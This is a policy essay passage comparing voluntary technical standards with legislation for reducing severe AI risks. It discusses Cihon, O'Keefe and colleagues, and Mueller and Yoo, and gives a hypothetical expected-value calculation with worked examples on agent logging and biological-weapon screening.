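Some people who worry about severe AI risks have long argued that standards deserve more attention. Cihon (2019) made this case in *Standards for AI Governance*, when the AI labs most concerned about those risks were largely absent from standards committees. He argued that a voluntary standard can spread around the world because other institutions will enforce it. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments that regulate a product should use international standards where suitable ones exist. Governments and large companies can also require their suppliers to follow a standard.

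If a government required AI in public hospitals to meet a good ISO standard for failing safely, a supplier might build every version of its product to that standard because that would be cheaper than maintaining two versions. This is why Cihon preferred ISO to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), even though the IEEE was further ahead with AI standards in 2019. He found government regulations that made ISO standards compulsory, but none that did so for IEEE standards.

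These pressures work best on what companies sell. Cihon accepted that market forces wouldn't make labs adopt safety standards for basic research, since customers rarely see it. That gap looks more serious after the Hugging Face hack, which began in a test environment. A hospital buying a finished product would have had no reason to ask how OpenAI ran its tests.

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung proposed a two-step plan. Researchers would first identify technical measures that make a catastrophic failure less likely, and then governments or others would ensure that leading developers adopted them, for instance by law. Standards bodies would connect the two steps.

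They warned against finishing the first step before starting the second, because building a standards body suited to the most advanced AI could take several years. Their ideal body would publish its standards for free, update them very quickly, and state how much each one reduces the worst risks, which would make it harder for a company to present a minor precaution as proof of safety.

In a comment on their post, Cihon added that it is hard to influence the leading companies in a field through standards, which usually spread what those companies already do to everyone else. In frontier AI, the leading companies are the ones whose behaviour matters most. Safety frameworks have since moved from good practice to legal duty, much as O'Keefe and his co-authors described, but through company policies rather than a standards body.

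A government can also make a standard compulsory for its suppliers without passing a new law. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, give the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. The United States made it a requirement through an executive order and purchasing rules. The same method could reach AI developers that want government contracts, but not those that can do without them.

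Mueller and Yoo go further, arguing that private standards are better than government regulation on architecture, expertise, agility and scale. Their point about architecture is that several standards can compete and users can choose the best. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. If a government had mandated Bluetooth early, it would have locked in the worse choice.

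Agencies can't match industry pay for AI expertise, which can be as much as $800,000 for new PhDs. A standards body can act more quickly than an agency because it can start work without new legal powers and revise its text without a formal rulemaking. Companies can also follow one standard in many countries, while a law normally applies only in the jurisdiction that passed it.

The argument about expertise is the most convincing. The argument about architecture is a good objection to laws that dictate technical details, but California's SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, and the EU AI Act leaves most details to standards and codes. The advantages in speed and scale are smaller than they look once a law relies on the standard. For example, EN 18286 took over three years, and Europe needed it because an international standard didn't fit the Act.

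Mueller and Yoo also warn against writing standards too early. In the 1980s, ISO designed a set of computer network standards in advance, with the support of many governments. The standards were too complicated and lost to the internet protocols, which engineers had already tested in practice. A standard for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet could fail in the same way. This favours building a capable standards body early, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, but writing methods into a standard only after they have been tested.

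### Objections to relying on standards

Mueller and Yoo answer the objection that companies can outspend charities on committee work by arguing that companies dominate government as well. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. The lobbying figures support their argument. But legislators, unlike members of a standards committee, have to face voters, which helps explain why preemption failed in the Senate in 2025 despite all the lobbyists in Washington.

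They also expect companies to restrain each other, because chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things. That should work for a dispute over a data format. It would help less with a proposed safety test that is expensive, since every model developer would have to pay for it and their suppliers would have little reason to side with the public.

A better suggestion of theirs is to require consensus within each group of participants, so that companies can't prevail by outnumbering civil society. This would give civil society a veto and make the committee fairer, but it would also slow agreement, and speed is one of the advantages Mueller and Yoo claim for standards.

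Another objection is that technical experts have no mandate to settle questions of value. An engineer can measure how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, but has no special authority to decide what error rate is acceptable. Mueller and Yoo accept that standards contain such judgements and argue that an open committee is a good place to negotiate them. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a committee that anyone can join still hears mostly from people with the time and money to attend. Mueller and Yoo themselves criticise ISO and IEC for making people take part through national bodies and charging about $250 for a copy of ISO/IEC 42001.

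Wasi and colleagues suggest a more sensible division of labour, in which legislators decide how much unfairness or danger to allow, and engineers write standards for measuring it and showing that it is within the limit. In practice, legislators often leave the limit undecided, as the EU's did with systemic risk.

Voluntary rules also do little to restrain the least careful developer. Mueller and Yoo rely on the threat of regulation, bad publicity and existing law to make such a company comply, and all of these depend on something outside the standards body. The threat of regulation is weak while Congress is deadlocked. Bad publicity matters less to a company that doesn't depend on public trust. The Federal Trade Commission can punish a company for falsely claiming to follow a standard, but a company can avoid that by never making the claim.

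Their reply works reasonably well for ordinary failures, which drive away customers and lead to lawsuits a developer can afford to lose, but badly for a catastrophe whose damages the developer couldn't pay. It also implies that standards can't entirely replace legislation. If everyone who now works on AI bills moved to standards committees, companies would have less reason to fear regulation, and so less reason to adopt strict standards.

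### How to estimate the value of extra effort

Someone with a year or a million dollars to spend needs to know what that extra effort would change. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

Value of added effort = change in the probability of adoption × share of developers bound × compliance rate × risk reduced

The first number is how much the extra effort raises the chance that the rule passes, not the chance itself. If a bill already has a 95% chance of passing, another campaigner can raise that chance by at most five percentage points, however good the bill is.

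The share of developers bound by a rule should be weighted by the risk each one creates. Suppose nine careful developers together create 10% of the risk and a tenth developer creates the other 90%. A standard that only the nine adopt binds 90% of developers but covers 10% of the risk.

The compliance rate is the share of those bound by a rule who follow it. The risk reduced is how much safer complying makes a developer than it would otherwise have been. If a developer already runs a test, a rule requiring that test reduces its risk only by stopping it from dropping the test later.

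### A case for a standard and a case for a statute

Suppose a charity can pay two specialists for two years to work on either a voluntary standard or a statute with the same requirement. The numbers are hypothetical.

In the first case, the standard requires AI agents to keep secure logs and ask before they delete anything. Banks and hospitals refuse to buy agents that don't, so the standard binds developers who create 60% of the risk. In the second case, the standard requires developers to screen models for help with biological weapons. Few customers care about that when they choose a product, so only the careful developers, who create 10% of the risk, adopt the standard.

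| | Standard for agents | Standard for biological screening | Statute in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability of adoption | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Share bound, weighted by risk | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| Compliance rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Risk reduced by complying | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Reduction in total risk | 0.96% | 0.16% | 0.36% |

For agents, the standard is worth about 2.7 times as much as the statute, because the specialists raise the chance of adoption by four times as much on a committee as in a legislature. This outweighs the statute's wider coverage.

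For biological screening, the statute is worth 2.25 times as much as the standard because the developers it binds create nine times as much of the risk. If the other numbers stay the same, the standard becomes the better choice when the developers it binds create more than 22.5% of the risk.

The result is also sensitive to the 5% assumed for the statute. If the bill were in Congress and faced a filibuster and a veto, two specialists might add only half a percentage point. The statute would then be worth 0.036%, and the standard would be worth more in both cases. If it were a state bill and one undecided governor wanted technical advice, they might add far more than 5 percentage points.

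### When one rule changes the chance of another

The table treats the standard and the statute as unrelated, but O'Keefe's plan depends on the standard leading to the statute. Suppose the statute on biological screening has a 30% chance of passing without a finished standard. It would cover 90% of the risk if it passed, so its expected coverage is 27%.

Now suppose a finished standard would raise the statute's chance to 50%, because legislators could copy tested wording. Coverage would be 90% if the statute passed and 10% if it didn't, for an average of 50%, which is 23 points higher than without the standard. The specialists raise the chance of finishing the standard by 20 percentage points, so their work on it is worth 4.6 points of coverage. Working on the statute would be worth 4.5 points, or 5% of 90. Working on the standard is now slightly better, though it was clearly worse in the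 table.

A standard can also make a law less likely. If opponents used the finished standard to argue that a law was unnecessary, and the law's chance of passing fell to 20%, average coverage would be 26%, slightly worse than with no standard. Anyone working on a voluntary rule for severe risks should therefore consider how both sides will use it in the next legislative session.

### Where extra effort looks most useful

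The spending figures give some idea of how crowded each stage is, though they can't be used as inputs to this formula. An extra $1 million is less than 1% of what lobbying firms received for AI work in 2025, and about 5% of what the two networks spent on Bores's race. The same amount could pay for several full-time experts on a standards committee for a year.

Questions can be neglected even at a stage of rule-setting where many people already work. Most of Washington's AI lobbyists also work on other subjects, and few are likely to specialise in what an auditor needs to see inside a frontier lab. One person who can explain this to legislators while they draft an audit requirement could do more for safety than another large advertising campaign.

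For severe risks, developing better tests is more promising than moving more experts into the existing standards committees, because hardly any of the committees' current projects deal with those risks. If researchers developed a cheap and reliable way to tell whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, companies could add it to their safety frameworks, legislators could require it, and a court could ask why a developer hadn't used it. Funders of that research don't need to guess correctly which stage will act first, but someone still has to work on a law that makes careless developers run the test.

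Few researchers can design such tests, and O'Keefe and colleagues caution against sending them to committees lightly. In a comment on their post, Cihon suggests that AI labs copy large companies by having dedicated staff follow the standards bodies full time and ask a safety researcher to attend a single meeting or check a draft when it matters.
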